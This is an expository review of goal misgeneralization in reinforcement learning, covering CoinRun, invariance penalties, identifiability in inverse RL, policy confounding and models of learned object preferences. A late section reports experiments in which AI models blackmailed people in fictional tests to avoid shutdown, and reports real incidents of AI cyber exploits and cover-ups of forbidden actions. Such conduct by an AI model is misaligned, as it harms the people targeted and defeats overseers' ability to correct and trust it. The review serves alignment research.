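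Of these cases, the invariance penalty changes the choice of feature only in the first row, where the goal feature is noisy and the cue's reliability varies. When the goal fully determines the reward and the agent can see what it needs, a policy that pursues the goal is optimal in every environment. A policy that follows a perfectly correlated cue does equally well in all of them, while one that follows an imperfect cue earns less return in at least one. Saengkyongam and colleagues reached the related conclusion that, in bandits, invariance matters only if something relevant to the reward is hidden. This comparison assumes that training finds the true optimum. In practice, training may still produce a policy that follows a cue that fails only in rare levels, because the loss is small.

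### Invariance under every intervention

One might object that the true cause of the reward is invariant by definition and that a cue is not. This objection rests on a principle given by Sonar and colleagues, that a set of variables are the direct causes of an outcome if and only if the outcome's probability, given those variables, stays the same under all interventions that leave the outcome's own mechanism alone. Moving the coin away from the wall is such an intervention. It changes the probability of a reward given that the agent reaches the end, but not given that it touches the coin, so the principle correctly identifies the coin as the cause.

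This definition requires a cause to be invariant under all interventions, but a training set contains only some of them. If none of those interventions separates the coin from the end of the level, both are invariant across the training set. A variable can therefore pass a limited number of invariance tests without being a cause.

Arjovsky and colleagues build this distinction into their notation, using one symbol for the training environments and another for all environments, including hypothetical ones such as a world in which somebody has switched off the Sun. In their example with a cause X₁ and an effect X₂, the larger set contains an environment that fixes X₂ at one million, where a predictor that relied on X₂ would fail badly. The learner never sees that environment and has to infer X₂'s unreliability from smaller differences between the environments it does see.

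Their test also has a gap because it compares outcomes only for feature values that occur in training. If every training level has a coin at the end, the test doesn't constrain what a model predicts when the end has no coin. If levels without a coin at the end appear in only one environment, the test has no second environment to compare it with. The model can learn about those levels from the average loss, but not from the invariance requirement.

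*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* defines spurious features in a way that has the same problem. Among representations whose relation to the outcome is fixed across environments, it selects the one that carries the most information about the outcome. If there is a unique best representation, the features it omits are spurious. When the coin and the end of the level always coincide, they carry the same information about the reward, so there is no unique best representation, and the end of the level doesn't count as spurious based on the training environments alone.

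Sonar and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions about how the training domains relate to the new ones, it may be impossible to find a policy that performs well in all of them. They add that the training domains must correspond to different interventions that leave the best actions unchanged. For the coin and the end of the level, the relevant intervention is moving one relative to the other.

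Langosco and colleagues suggest that invariant predictors might help, which is right if the coin's position differs between training environments, but not if only the scenery and enemies do. Even then, invariance adds little in the CoinRun calculation, because the coin-seeker already has the higher average return. The suggestion is more promising for tasks with noisy rewards or hidden information, where ordinary training can favour an unreliable cue.

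"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" notes that CoinRun's randomly generated levels were varied enough to teach robust skills, but that preventing goal misgeneralization took a different kind of diversity. It also describes the relation between states and rewards in the training levels as underspecified, so the failure is unavoidable if the learning algorithm's biases don't match the designer's intention.

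### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Researchers met the same ambiguity earlier in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer watches an agent act and tries to work out which reward function it is maximizing. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separated the harmless part of this ambiguity from the part that more evidence can remove.

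Representational unidentifiability, the harmless part, arises because different reward functions can express the same incentives. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which policies are best. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states give an agent the same incentives as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. No experiment can distinguish these functions, but an observer doesn't need to distinguish them to predict the agent's behaviour. A constant reward is a special case because it makes every behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with anything the observer sees.

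Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions explain everything observed so far but would lead to different behaviour somewhere else. Amin and Singh illustrate it with an agent in a grid of squares divided by walls. From every starting point, the agent takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x carries a reward, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller one, and the agent passes through y whenever that doesn't lengthen its route. Its behaviour in this grid fits both explanations. Moving the walls reveals that y is rewarding, and another arrangement of the walls shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is no more than 4.

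For each environment E and the policy π that the agent follows there, K(E, π) is the set of reward functions for which π is optimal. After several experiments, the remaining candidates are the reward functions that belong to all of these sets. A new experiment therefore removes a candidate only if the agent's policy in that environment is not optimal for it. If the policy is optimal for two remaining candidates, both survive, however different the environment looks.

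When the observer can choose the environments freely, the ambiguity disappears quickly. Amin and Singh describe an experimenter who can make any action lead from any state to any other. The experimenter first finds the agent's best state by offering it choices between pairs of states and discarding the one it rejects each time, then finds the worst state in a similar way. For each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. If it prefers to stay, the experimenter improves the odds of the gamble, and otherwise worsens them. Each choice halves the range in which the state's reward can lie.

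The number of experiments grows logarithmically with the number of states and the required precision, because a single environment can test many states at once. For 100 states and a precision of one part in a thousand, this procedure needs about two dozen environments. It works because each environment makes the agent choose between alternatives the observer couldn't yet rank. Even a million mazes would reveal less if they all let the agent visit x and y on the same path.

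Real experimenters seldom have this freedom. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only choose from a fixed collection of environments, for example by building walls in a maze. If two reward functions lead to the same behavior in every maze in the collection, trying every maze won't show which one is correct. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid with a maximum reward of 10, they tried many mazes and settings, but the best result from a single environment still had an error above 5 on at least one square.

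*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a related positive result for agents whose objective includes a bonus for varying their actions. Such an agent chooses better actions more often but still sometimes chooses the others, so its behaviour shows how strongly it prefers one action to another. Demonstrations in different environments then determine the reward function up to an added constant, but again only if the environments differ sufficiently.

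Langosco and colleagues make the connection to goal misgeneralization. The roles differ, since in CoinRun the designer knows the reward function but not what the agent will pursue. Still, the evidence has the same gap, because the agent trains only on levels where the coin and the end of the level call for the same behaviour, and only the test includes levels that distinguish them.

### Goal-environment ambiguity

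Friedl and colleagues prove a general result about training under goal-environment ambiguity, in which two goals share the same optimal policies throughout training. They define an agent as a rule that assigns a policy to every distribution of situations, so that it can adapt when conditions change. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy for each one is optimal. Another goal diverges substantially from the intended one if, on some distribution, every policy optimal for that other goal performs very badly on the intended goal.

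Their Lemma 1 concerns a training method that may produce any agent robustly capable on the training distributions. If training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one, the method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes its goal.

The proof constructs an agent that pursues the divergent goal optimally under every distribution, including those outside training. The two goals have the same optimal policies under the training distributions, so this agent also pursues the intended goal optimally there. The training method may therefore produce it. Under the distribution where the goals diverge, the agent remains capable but does very badly on the intended goal. In CoinRun, such an agent runs expertly to the end of any level, wherever the coin is.

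The lemma establishes a possibility without giving its probability, and it assumes that training is indifferent between robustly capable agents. One could object that this assumption is never literally true, because a real algorithm starting from particular initial weights will usually favour some solutions over others. Friedl and colleagues anticipate part of this objection by defining indifference relative to what the developers know. The algorithm may strongly favour one agent, but if the developers can't tell which, they have no assurance that it will be the right one.

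The proof about objectives requires no such assumption about the algorithm. It compares the scores of two policies without determining which one training will find. It also applies to suboptimal policies, provided they behave alike. But its conclusion is weaker, because the two policies can tie even if the algorithm always learns the intended goal.

### What lies outside the proof

An objective can separate the two policies if it depends on something other than their behaviour and rewards in training, such as the size of a network's weights. Two networks may act identically in every training level while one needs larger weights to do so, and a penalty on weight size will favour the other. Sonar and colleagues mention weight penalties among the common ways of improving generalization, along with methods that limit how much information a representation carries.

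These penalties break the tie, but whether they favour the goal or the cue depends on how each appears to the network. If a network can detect a tall wall with smaller weights than it needs to detect a small coin, a weight penalty will favour running to the end.

Some invariance methods also constrain the representation directly. The method for block MDPs trains its shared features so that a classifier cannot identify which environment they came from. The proof does not cover this penalty, because it depends on the network's internal features, but the penalty still does not favor the coin over the end wall. If coins and end walls are equally common and appear in the same places in every environment, neither feature helps the classifier, so the penalty discourages neither.

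The proof also requires the two policies to agree exactly, which trained networks rarely do. A network may recognise the wall from further away than it recognises the coin, and so plan its jumps slightly better. The end-runner would then score higher during training, even though the same behaviour satisfies both goals.

Information from outside the training rewards can also break the tie. A designer might tell the agent that the goal is the coin, or ask a person to judge its behaviour in a new level. In either case, the objective has an input that differs between the two policies, so the premise of the proof no longer holds.

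### Habits that hide the difference

The proof refers to situations that arise in training, and these depend partly on the agent's behavior. An environment may allow a situation that would separate the goal from a cue, but an agent with settled habits may never enter it. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call the resulting false correlation policy confounding. The agent helps create this correlation, whereas the experimenters created the one in CoinRun by fixing the coin's position.

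Their main example is a maze with two goals at the far end, one green and one purple. The agent sees a green or purple signal once, at the start, and must reach the goal of that colour. It can remember the signal. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the right goal, a penalty of 1 for reaching the wrong one, and a penalty of 0.1 for each step.

A trained agent takes the upper path after one signal and the lower path after the other. Once it does this consistently, its position reveals which signal it saw, and it can forget the signal without losing any reward. Suau and colleagues then put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze that made the agent slip from one path to the other. Agents that had performed well in training could no longer choose the right goal reliably. Agents could also cross between the paths in the original maze, but the trained agents had stopped doing so.

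The formal definition compares what the agent observes with what would happen under an intervention. Let Φ(s) be the part of state s that the agent's representation retains, and let a be an action. The policy π confounds the representation if, for some state and action,

Rπ(Φ(s), a) ≠ Rπ(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same kind of inequality holds for the probabilities of the next state. The left side is the reward in the states that the agent visits under π. The expression do(Φ(s)) means setting the retained features to their values by outside intervention and considering every state that shares them, visited or not. For an agent that follows the optimal policy, standing at the green goal always means a reward of 1. If an experimenter places the agent there, the reward may be 1 or −1, depending on the signal.

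Suau and colleagues prove that a policy confounds an agent's representation whenever following it lets the agent predict rewards and transitions from fewer variables than the full environment requires. Such a shortcut can even be optimal, as in the maze, where the best policy makes the signal redundant after the first step.

The training algorithm affects how serious the problem is. PPO learns from episodes its current policy has just produced. In three small grid worlds, its performance in the altered environments first improved and then declined as the agent settled on one route. DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, continued to perform optimally in both versions of each environment because its store included episodes from earlier and more varied policies. When Suau and colleagues reduced the store from 100,000 experiences to the latest 10,000, DQN's performance in the icy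 maze also fell.

Random behaviour can help by taking the agent off its usual route. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the maze, but it was not enough in a second task, where the agent had to fetch a key at the beginning of a corridor and then open a door at the end. In training, the agent always had the key by the time it came near the door, so it could use its position as a sign that it had the key. In the test, it started near the door without one. A few random steps will rarely take an agent to the door without passing the key first.

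Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, examines another partial remedy, which many algorithms already contain. The advantage of an action is the return expected after taking it minus the average return expected from the state. Subtracting the average makes training less noisy. Suau shows that, when a representation Φ merges several states, the advantage can be written as

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃).

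Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and Q̃ is the average expected return of the other state-action pairs that the representation doesn't separate from (s, a). P is the share of the agent's experience with that representation that comes from (s, a). The multiplier is 0.01 for a pair that makes up 99% of this experience and 0.99 for one that makes up 1%. Rare experiences therefore count for more than they would if the algorithm used expected returns directly. In three simple environments, agents trained with advantages coped with unfamiliar routes, while those trained with expected returns did not.

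This correction is not always enough, since PPO normally uses advantages too and still failed in the 2023 experiments. Suau finds that implementation details, including the number of episodes in each update and whether the algorithm rescales the advantages, can significantly change what the agent learns. If a pair never occurs, the multiplier has no experience to enlarge.

The same limit applies to the displaced coins in set B. If the end-runner never hit one by chance, it would reach the end without a reward in 20% of the levels, which is evidence against its habit. But it would never receive a reward from a displaced coin, so an algorithm that learned only from this agent's episodes could discover that the end of the level is unreliable without learning what to pursue instead.

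## What the agent learns when training leaves the choice open

If an agent earns the same reward for seeking the coin as for running to the end of the level, the reward cannot determine which it will do when the coin is somewhere else. Yet the CoinRun agents repeatedly ran to the end, with different random seeds, so chance alone doesn't explain their choice. *Inductive bias* is anything in a learner's architecture, algorithm or earlier training that makes it prefer one of several solutions that fit the training equally well.

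### How a bias breaks a tie

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a network must output 1 in every training level and computes its output as ax + by, where x is the strength of the signal from the coin, y is the strength of the signal from the end wall, and a and b are weights that start at zero. The coin is small and the wall is tall, so x is always 1 and y is always 3.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its signal, so b grows three times as fast as a. Training stops when a + 3b = 1, which happens at a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. The weights a = 1 and b = 0 would fit the training levels just as well, but gradient descent does not reach them from this starting point. The trained network outputs 0.1 for a coin without a wall and 0.9 for a wall without a coin, only because the wall produces larger numbers inside the network.

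Langosco and colleagues expect agents to often learn the cue instead of the goal, because cues tend to be easier to learn. A cue may use simpler features, or features that the network is biased towards. It may also be denser, meaning the agent encounters it more often than the goal and gets more practice at pursuing it. They suggest this as one reason why their agent in the maze of keys and chests learned to collect keys. The agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

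Evolution provides an analogy. It selects for genetic fitness, yet people generally care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants. A meal is immediate and easy to recognise, unlike fitness, which is a distant result of many actions. Langosco and colleagues also cite 2010 work by Singh and others that found that agents with limited experience or computing power often get more of the true reward when they train on a substitute for it. A cue can therefore help during training, which makes relying on it harder to dismiss as a defect of the algorithm.

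### Do simpler goals win?

A more general proposal is that training selects the simplest goal that works. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a forum post that records a discussion at a summer school, supports this with a geometric argument about a network with only three parameters. The networks that pursue a given goal form a surface in three-dimensional space if the goal fixes one parameter, and a line if it fixes two. A search that starts at a random point and moves downhill is more likely to end on the surface than on the line, so training should more often produce goals that need fewer parameters.

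The post applies this to a game in which an agent collects apples for points and shields for protection against monsters. Training episodes were short and full of monsters, so both objects were worth collecting. In a longer test, the agent kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. The goal "collect shields and apples" fits this behaviour and is simpler than "collect apples, and collect shields while there are monsters".

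The argument is a conjecture, presented without experiments. Its CoinRun example is also somewhat unfair, because it compares "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". The second goal contains the first, so it is bound to be more complex. The designer's goal was just to reach the coin, and it isn't obvious that a network needs more parameters for that than for reaching the end.

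A commenter on the post suggested that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how many parameters each one needs. Another example in the post fits this suggestion. An agent was rewarded for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. It first chopped every tree it could, then learned to chop only when more than six remained, because indiscriminate chopping reduced its future rewards. The reward eventually corrected the simpler, earlier habit. When a cue is perfectly correlated with the goal, the reward provides no such correction, so an early habit can be permanent.

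### Yellow gems and red lines

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the agent could learn to seek either a place or an object. Langosco and colleagues built another maze to remove the advantage that a fixed place might have. During training, the agent had to reach a yellow diagonal line, which could be anywhere in the maze. The line's colour and shape identified it equally well. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between colour and shape.

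The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it usually went to the yellow gem, in 89% of 102 trials. This count excludes mazes in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The behaviour is goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines, but correct if the designer wanted it to collect yellow things. The training reward was the same under either intention, so the agent's preference for colour came entirely from its bias.

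### One agent, two substitutes for the goal

A single agent can learn more than one cue. Langosco and colleagues used PPO, which trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic estimates the remaining reward from the screen image, and the algorithm uses these estimates to calculate which actions turned out better than expected. After training, the policy acts without the critic.

To find out what the CoinRun critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues gave it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also measured how strongly each part of the image affected the estimate, and found that the end wall had at least as much effect as the coin.

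They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value estimate peaked when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. If the policy had pursued the states with the highest estimated value, the agent would have stopped just before the wall or come back after passing through it.

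The policy therefore seems to have learned to move right, while the critic learned to value being at the wall. In training, an episode ended when the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so the training levels didn't separate moving right from reaching the wall, or either of these from reaching the coin. The disagreement also matters for anyone checking an agent by examining its critic. As Langosco and colleagues point out, even if the critic had learned to value the coin, the policy might not have sought it.

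### Preferences in 108 agents

These experiments each tested one choice between a goal and a cue. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) measured such choices systematically. Its agents moved through generated mazes of 8 × 8 squares, which they saw as small colour images. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for every other step, and an episode ended after at most 200 steps.

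The 12 goal objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained one copy further on each of the eight red or black objects, which added 96 agents for a total of 108. Each stage of training lasted three million steps. In a maze whose only object is a red cross, an agent earns the same reward by seeking red things, crosses, or any object.

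For the tests, Brown and Young added another colour, green, and two more shapes. The resulting 24 objects can be paired in 276 ways. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, and they recorded which object it reached first, if either.

An agent in such an unfamiliar situation might have behaved erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that the agent prefers object A to object B with probability

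1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

This is how the Elo system rates chess players from their game results. If an agent tends to choose crosses over rings and rings over diamonds, the formula implies that it will choose crosses over diamonds by a still larger margin. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. With near-ties excluded, the scores correctly predicted 89.7% of the time which object the agent reached more often. This average covers the 108 agents and another 190 that trained with an extra, unrewarded object in some of their mazes. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects, even though their training had never required them to choose between two rewarded ones.

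### Shape, colour and earlier goals

Shape usually had more influence than colour on what an agent pursued. For example, an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses of other colours to red objects of other shapes. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Of all the features, crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

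Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue objects and diamonds much more than one trained on the red cross alone. The second stage added crosses to the things it pursued. In general, agents trained on goals with a wider variety of features pursued more kinds of objects.

When the two goals shared a feature, the earlier preference also hindered the new one. Brown and Young trained an agent on a red diamond and then on a red cross. Its preference for red grew stronger, but its preference for crosses was far weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross. It already went to red things, so it could find the new goal without learning to recognize a cross. The training curves fit this explanation. An agent's reward often dropped when the goal changed and then quickly recovered,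 but in some cases it didn't drop because the new goal had a feature the agent already preferred.

The order of training matters when the goals share a feature. Agents were often much less likely to value crosses if the cross came second than if it came first. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

Psychologists who study animal learning call a similar effect blocking. A rat that has learned to expect food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the tone already predicts the food.

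### The latent policy gradient model

Brown and Young wanted to predict these preferences from an agent's training history alone. Their model, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training changes those numbers.

The model describes an object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and zeros elsewhere. The ten changing numbers form another list, w. A table S, the saliency matrix, sets how quickly the agent learns about each feature and how much learning about one feature affects another. The value of an object to the agent is

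v = φ · Sw.

If the maze contains one object, the agent reaches it with probability

p = exp(v) / (1 + exp(v)).

With two objects, the probability of reaching object A first is exp(v_A) / (exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

To simulate a stage of training on a goal φ without other objects, the model adjusts w in small steps to increase

J = p + τ · h(p), with h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

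The first term is the probability of reaching the goal. The second, the entropy, is largest when p is one half, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming completely reliable. The constant τ sets how strong this effect is. The slope of J with respect to w is

(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ,

where v is the value of the goal and Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. The direction, Sᵀφ, stays the same throughout the stage. The factor 1 − τv shrinks as the goal becomes more valuable and reaches zero when v = 1/τ, at which point learning stops. If the agent trains on a second goal, the simulation continues from the w it has reached.

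This gives a simple formula for the side effects of training. If the goal has value v₀ at the start of a stage and the stage runs until learning stops, the value of any other object φ′ changes by

(1/τ − v₀) · (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ).

Each entry in the table SSᵀ measures how similar two features are for the network, and the diagonal entries show how strongly each feature drives learning. In the fitted model, the diagonal entries are 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond. The coin and the wall in the calculation at the start of this section behave the same way, with strengths of 1 and 9, the squares of their signals.

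The fitted value of τ is 0.698, so a goal's value stops increasing at about 1.43. The following values are calculated from the formula with the fitted numbers, assuming for simplicity that all values start at zero and every stage runs until learning stops.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
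| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

When trained on a red cross, the agent assigns about two thirds of the value to the cross, but when trained on a red diamond, it assigns less than half to the diamond. After training on the red diamond, the agent already values a red cross at 0.60, because the value of red outweighs the slightly negative value of crosses. That leaves only 0.83 to learn in the second stage, and a third of it goes to red. The cross ends up at 0.36 when it comes second and 0.82 when it comes first. The diamond keeps nearly all of its value after the agent moves on to the red cross.

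### How well the model predicts

The model has 57 adjustable constants, which are the entries of S, the value of τ and a starting value for w. Brown and Young fitted a single set of constants to the choices of all 298 agents. They measured the remaining difference between predicted and observed choices with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The model's error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for a guess that every outcome is equally likely. Scores fitted separately to each agent's own choices had an error of 0.092, so the model leaves a good deal of the behaviour unexplained.

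When Brown and Young left out a quarter of the training histories and predicted them from the rest, the error rose only slightly, to 0.153. A version of the model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the behavior of agents with two stages much better than guessing. The model correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in 79.0% of the clear cases when Brown and Young ignored episodes that ended with neither object, and in 87.7% when they included that third outcome in the calculation.

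If the model uses only the last goal the agent trained on, its error rises to 0.204. If it uses both goals but not their order, the error is 0.153, almost as low as for the full model. Order effects are strong in particular cases but account for little of the overall variation in these agents, and the model may not fully capture them.

The study used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent with a single random seed. It also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. This assumption suits red crosses better than a goal such as "help the user without deceiving anyone", which doesn't divide into visible parts.

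### Which feature will win?

Langosco and colleagues found that agents in their maze followed colour over shape, whereas Brown and Young found that agents in theirs usually followed shape over colour. Brown and Young's result matches earlier work on image classifiers that use convolutional networks, as their agents do. A designer who had read only one of these papers might have predicted the wrong result for the other maze.

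The results don't contradict each other, because neither concerns colour and shape in general. Langosco and colleagues tested yellow against one diagonal line, in a different game with different images. In Brown and Young's data, the agent trained on a red diamond also preferred colour to shape. A thin line on a detailed background may be hard for a network to pick out, much as a small diamond was in Brown and Young's maze, but nobody has tested this explanation.

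Predicting which feature the agent will follow therefore requires measurements on the particular features, network and training history. Brown and Young's model makes this practical in a small world, where a researcher can train many agents, fit a table of saliencies and predict the next agent's preferences before training it. But those measurements come from tests that separate the features. For a large model that will act in situations nobody has listed, the designer may not know which cues to include in the table.

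### Giving the agent a description of the task

A designer can try to change the bias instead of predicting it. Starace (2023) explored doing this by giving the agent a description of its task. An agent that receives a statement of its goal along with its view of the level is called goal-conditioned.

A description does not remove the tie by itself. If the words "get the coin" accompany every training level, an agent that ignores them and runs right still earns the full reward. The words can help only if the network already connects "coin" with the object, perhaps from earlier training on text and labelled pictures. The description then makes the coin easier to learn about, as a stronger signal would. If the designer also trains the agent on other tasks with other descriptions, the agent has to use the words, because the same screen may require different actions.

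Describing the intended goal may not be enough if the training or the examples have made something else easy to learn. With the language model Gopher, for example, the rule stated in the prompt did not outweigh the pattern in the examples.

### Teaching the reasons for a rule

Companies that train language models have more ways to shape what a model brings to its final training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes experiments on Claude, Anthropic's language model. In earlier tests, some AI models, including Claude 4, had resorted to blackmail when placed in fictional situations where misconduct would help them reach a goal or avoid being shut down.

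Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations and included very little autonomous use of software tools. Where the training gave no guidance, they argue, the model relied on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. On this account, that earlier learning acted as an inductive bias. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

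Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a temptation like those in the tests and did not give in. This reduced the average rate of misconduct in three tests only from 22% to 15%. They then generated the responses with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to reason about its values, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still resisted temptation in every transcript, but it more often explained why, and the rate of misconduct fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, the rate fell to about 1%.

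The right behaviour in these transcripts, as in the coin levels, fit more than one lesson. A model could learn to avoid one recognisable kind of trap, or learn the principle that made the behaviour right. The reasons seem to have made the principle easier to learn.

Kutasov and colleagues tried a less direct method. They wrote conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. The assistant had no tools, and its own interests were not at stake. Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations produced the same improvement as training on 85 million tokens of transcripts that resembled the tests. It also led to better behaviour in a broader automated assessment. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution,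 Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

In another set of experiments, Kutasov and colleagues changed models' background knowledge by training them on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behaved well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large, carefully made collection of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, much as early goals persisted in Brown and Young's mazes. Anthropic reports a related finding from the Model Spec Midtraining project, where teaching a model the content of its written principles improved how it generalized from later alignment training.

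The documents contain information about what the designer wants, so these methods do more than adjust a bias. Human answers about new situations also provide such information, but these methods influence the model before training on the reward begins. They cannot make up for a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect them to stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that encourage cheating, and they admit that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, so they had not entirely taken on the character that the documents described.

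Seven months later, AI systems were still seriously misbehaving outside fictional tests. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies the internal workings of models, argues that this work is increasingly necessary, partly to predict how training will shape a model's alignment.

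These incidents do not contradict the experiments, which used older models and a limited set of tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that direct training on the test situations generalized badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The experiments are good evidence that teaching a model reasons can push it towards the intended principle, but weaker evidence that it has learned that principle rather than a somewhat broader habit, because both may produce the same behaviour in all of the tests.

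## Building training levels where the goal and the cue come apart

A designer who can change the training levels doesn't have to rely on the learner's biases. If even one CoinRun level has its coin away from the end, seeking the coin and running to the end can earn different rewards there. Which policy the agent learns then depends on how often training includes such levels and how much reward the agent loses in them by following the cue.

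### The sweeps of 2022

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which they placed the coin at random. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 of the usual 100,000, made the agents run past displaced coins much less often, and larger shares helped more. They separately counted how often each agent died or got stuck in its training levels, to avoid mistaking a lack of skill for a wrong goal.

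A little variation helped less in the cheese maze. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region of the upper right corner, and enlarged that region from size 1 to size 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when tested with the cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This was somewhat surprising, because the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was.

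The amount of reward lost by following the cue may explain the difference. With a discount factor of 0.999, a mouse that heads for the corner and then needs six extra steps to reach the cheese still gets 99.4% of the reward. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin may get nothing. Small cheese regions therefore separated the goal from the cue in most mazes, but with only a slight difference in reward.

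Neither sweep used an invariance penalty. All the agents trained with PPO, as before, and the new levels changed only which behaviour earned more reward.

Brown and Young's model of object preferences suggests how such levels change what an agent learns. Suppose a maze contains a red cross as the goal and an unrewarded red diamond, and the agent starts without preferences. If we ignore the entropy term and differences in salience, the value of crosses rises in proportion to the probability that the agent fails to reach the goal first, and the value of red rises in proportion to the probability that it reaches neither object. These start at two thirds and one third, so crosses initially gain value twice as fast as red. Once the agent nearly always reaches one of the objects, red almost stops gaining value. If the maze contained only the red cross, crosses and red would gain value at the same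 rate.

### What an invariance penalty could add

Suppose 2% of the coins are displaced in set B and none in set A, and the end-runner again hits 30% of displaced coins by chance. It earns 10 in A and 9.86 in B, a total of 0.14 less than the coin-seeker. The variance of its two returns is 0.0049, so a variance penalty with a weight of about 29 would double its disadvantage. The larger disadvantage could matter in practice, because training that stops short of the optimum may leave a loss of 0.14 uncorrected. As before, the penalty adds nothing if coins are displaced equally often in both sets.

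The designer could also double the loss by displacing 4% of the coins in B instead of 2%, which requires no penalty and no comparison between sets. A designer who can sort levels into sets with different shares of displaced coins can usually also generate more levels with displaced coins. The problem is harder when useful levels are rare in a large space of possible levels and nobody has labelled them, because the training method then has to find them.

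### Average return and worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues approach this problem through *regret*, the return the best policy would get in a level minus the return the agent gets there. With G(π, θ) again standing for the expected return of policy π in level θ when the reward is for the goal,

Regret(π, θ) = max G(π′, θ) − G(π, θ),

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. A level is *distinguishing*, by a margin d, if some policy that follows the cue perfectly has a regret of more than d there. Not every such policy needs to do badly. After reaching the corner, for example, one mouse may stay there while another goes on to the cheese, and both have followed the cue perfectly.

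Let α again be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let β be their larger share in deployment. (This β is unrelated to the weight in the variance penalty.) The risk is greatest when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and training may stop at any policy within ε of the best average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies follows the cue perfectly and falls more than βd short of the best average return in deployment.

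The proof uses the earlier point that a policy which follows the cue loses at most α on average in training, and here α is within the tolerance. In each distinguishing level, the constructed policy acts like a cue-following policy whose regret in that level is more than d. These levels make up a share β of deployment, so the constructed policy's average loss in deployment is greater than βd. The theorem shows that ordinary training may produce this policy, but whether it does depends on the learner's biases.

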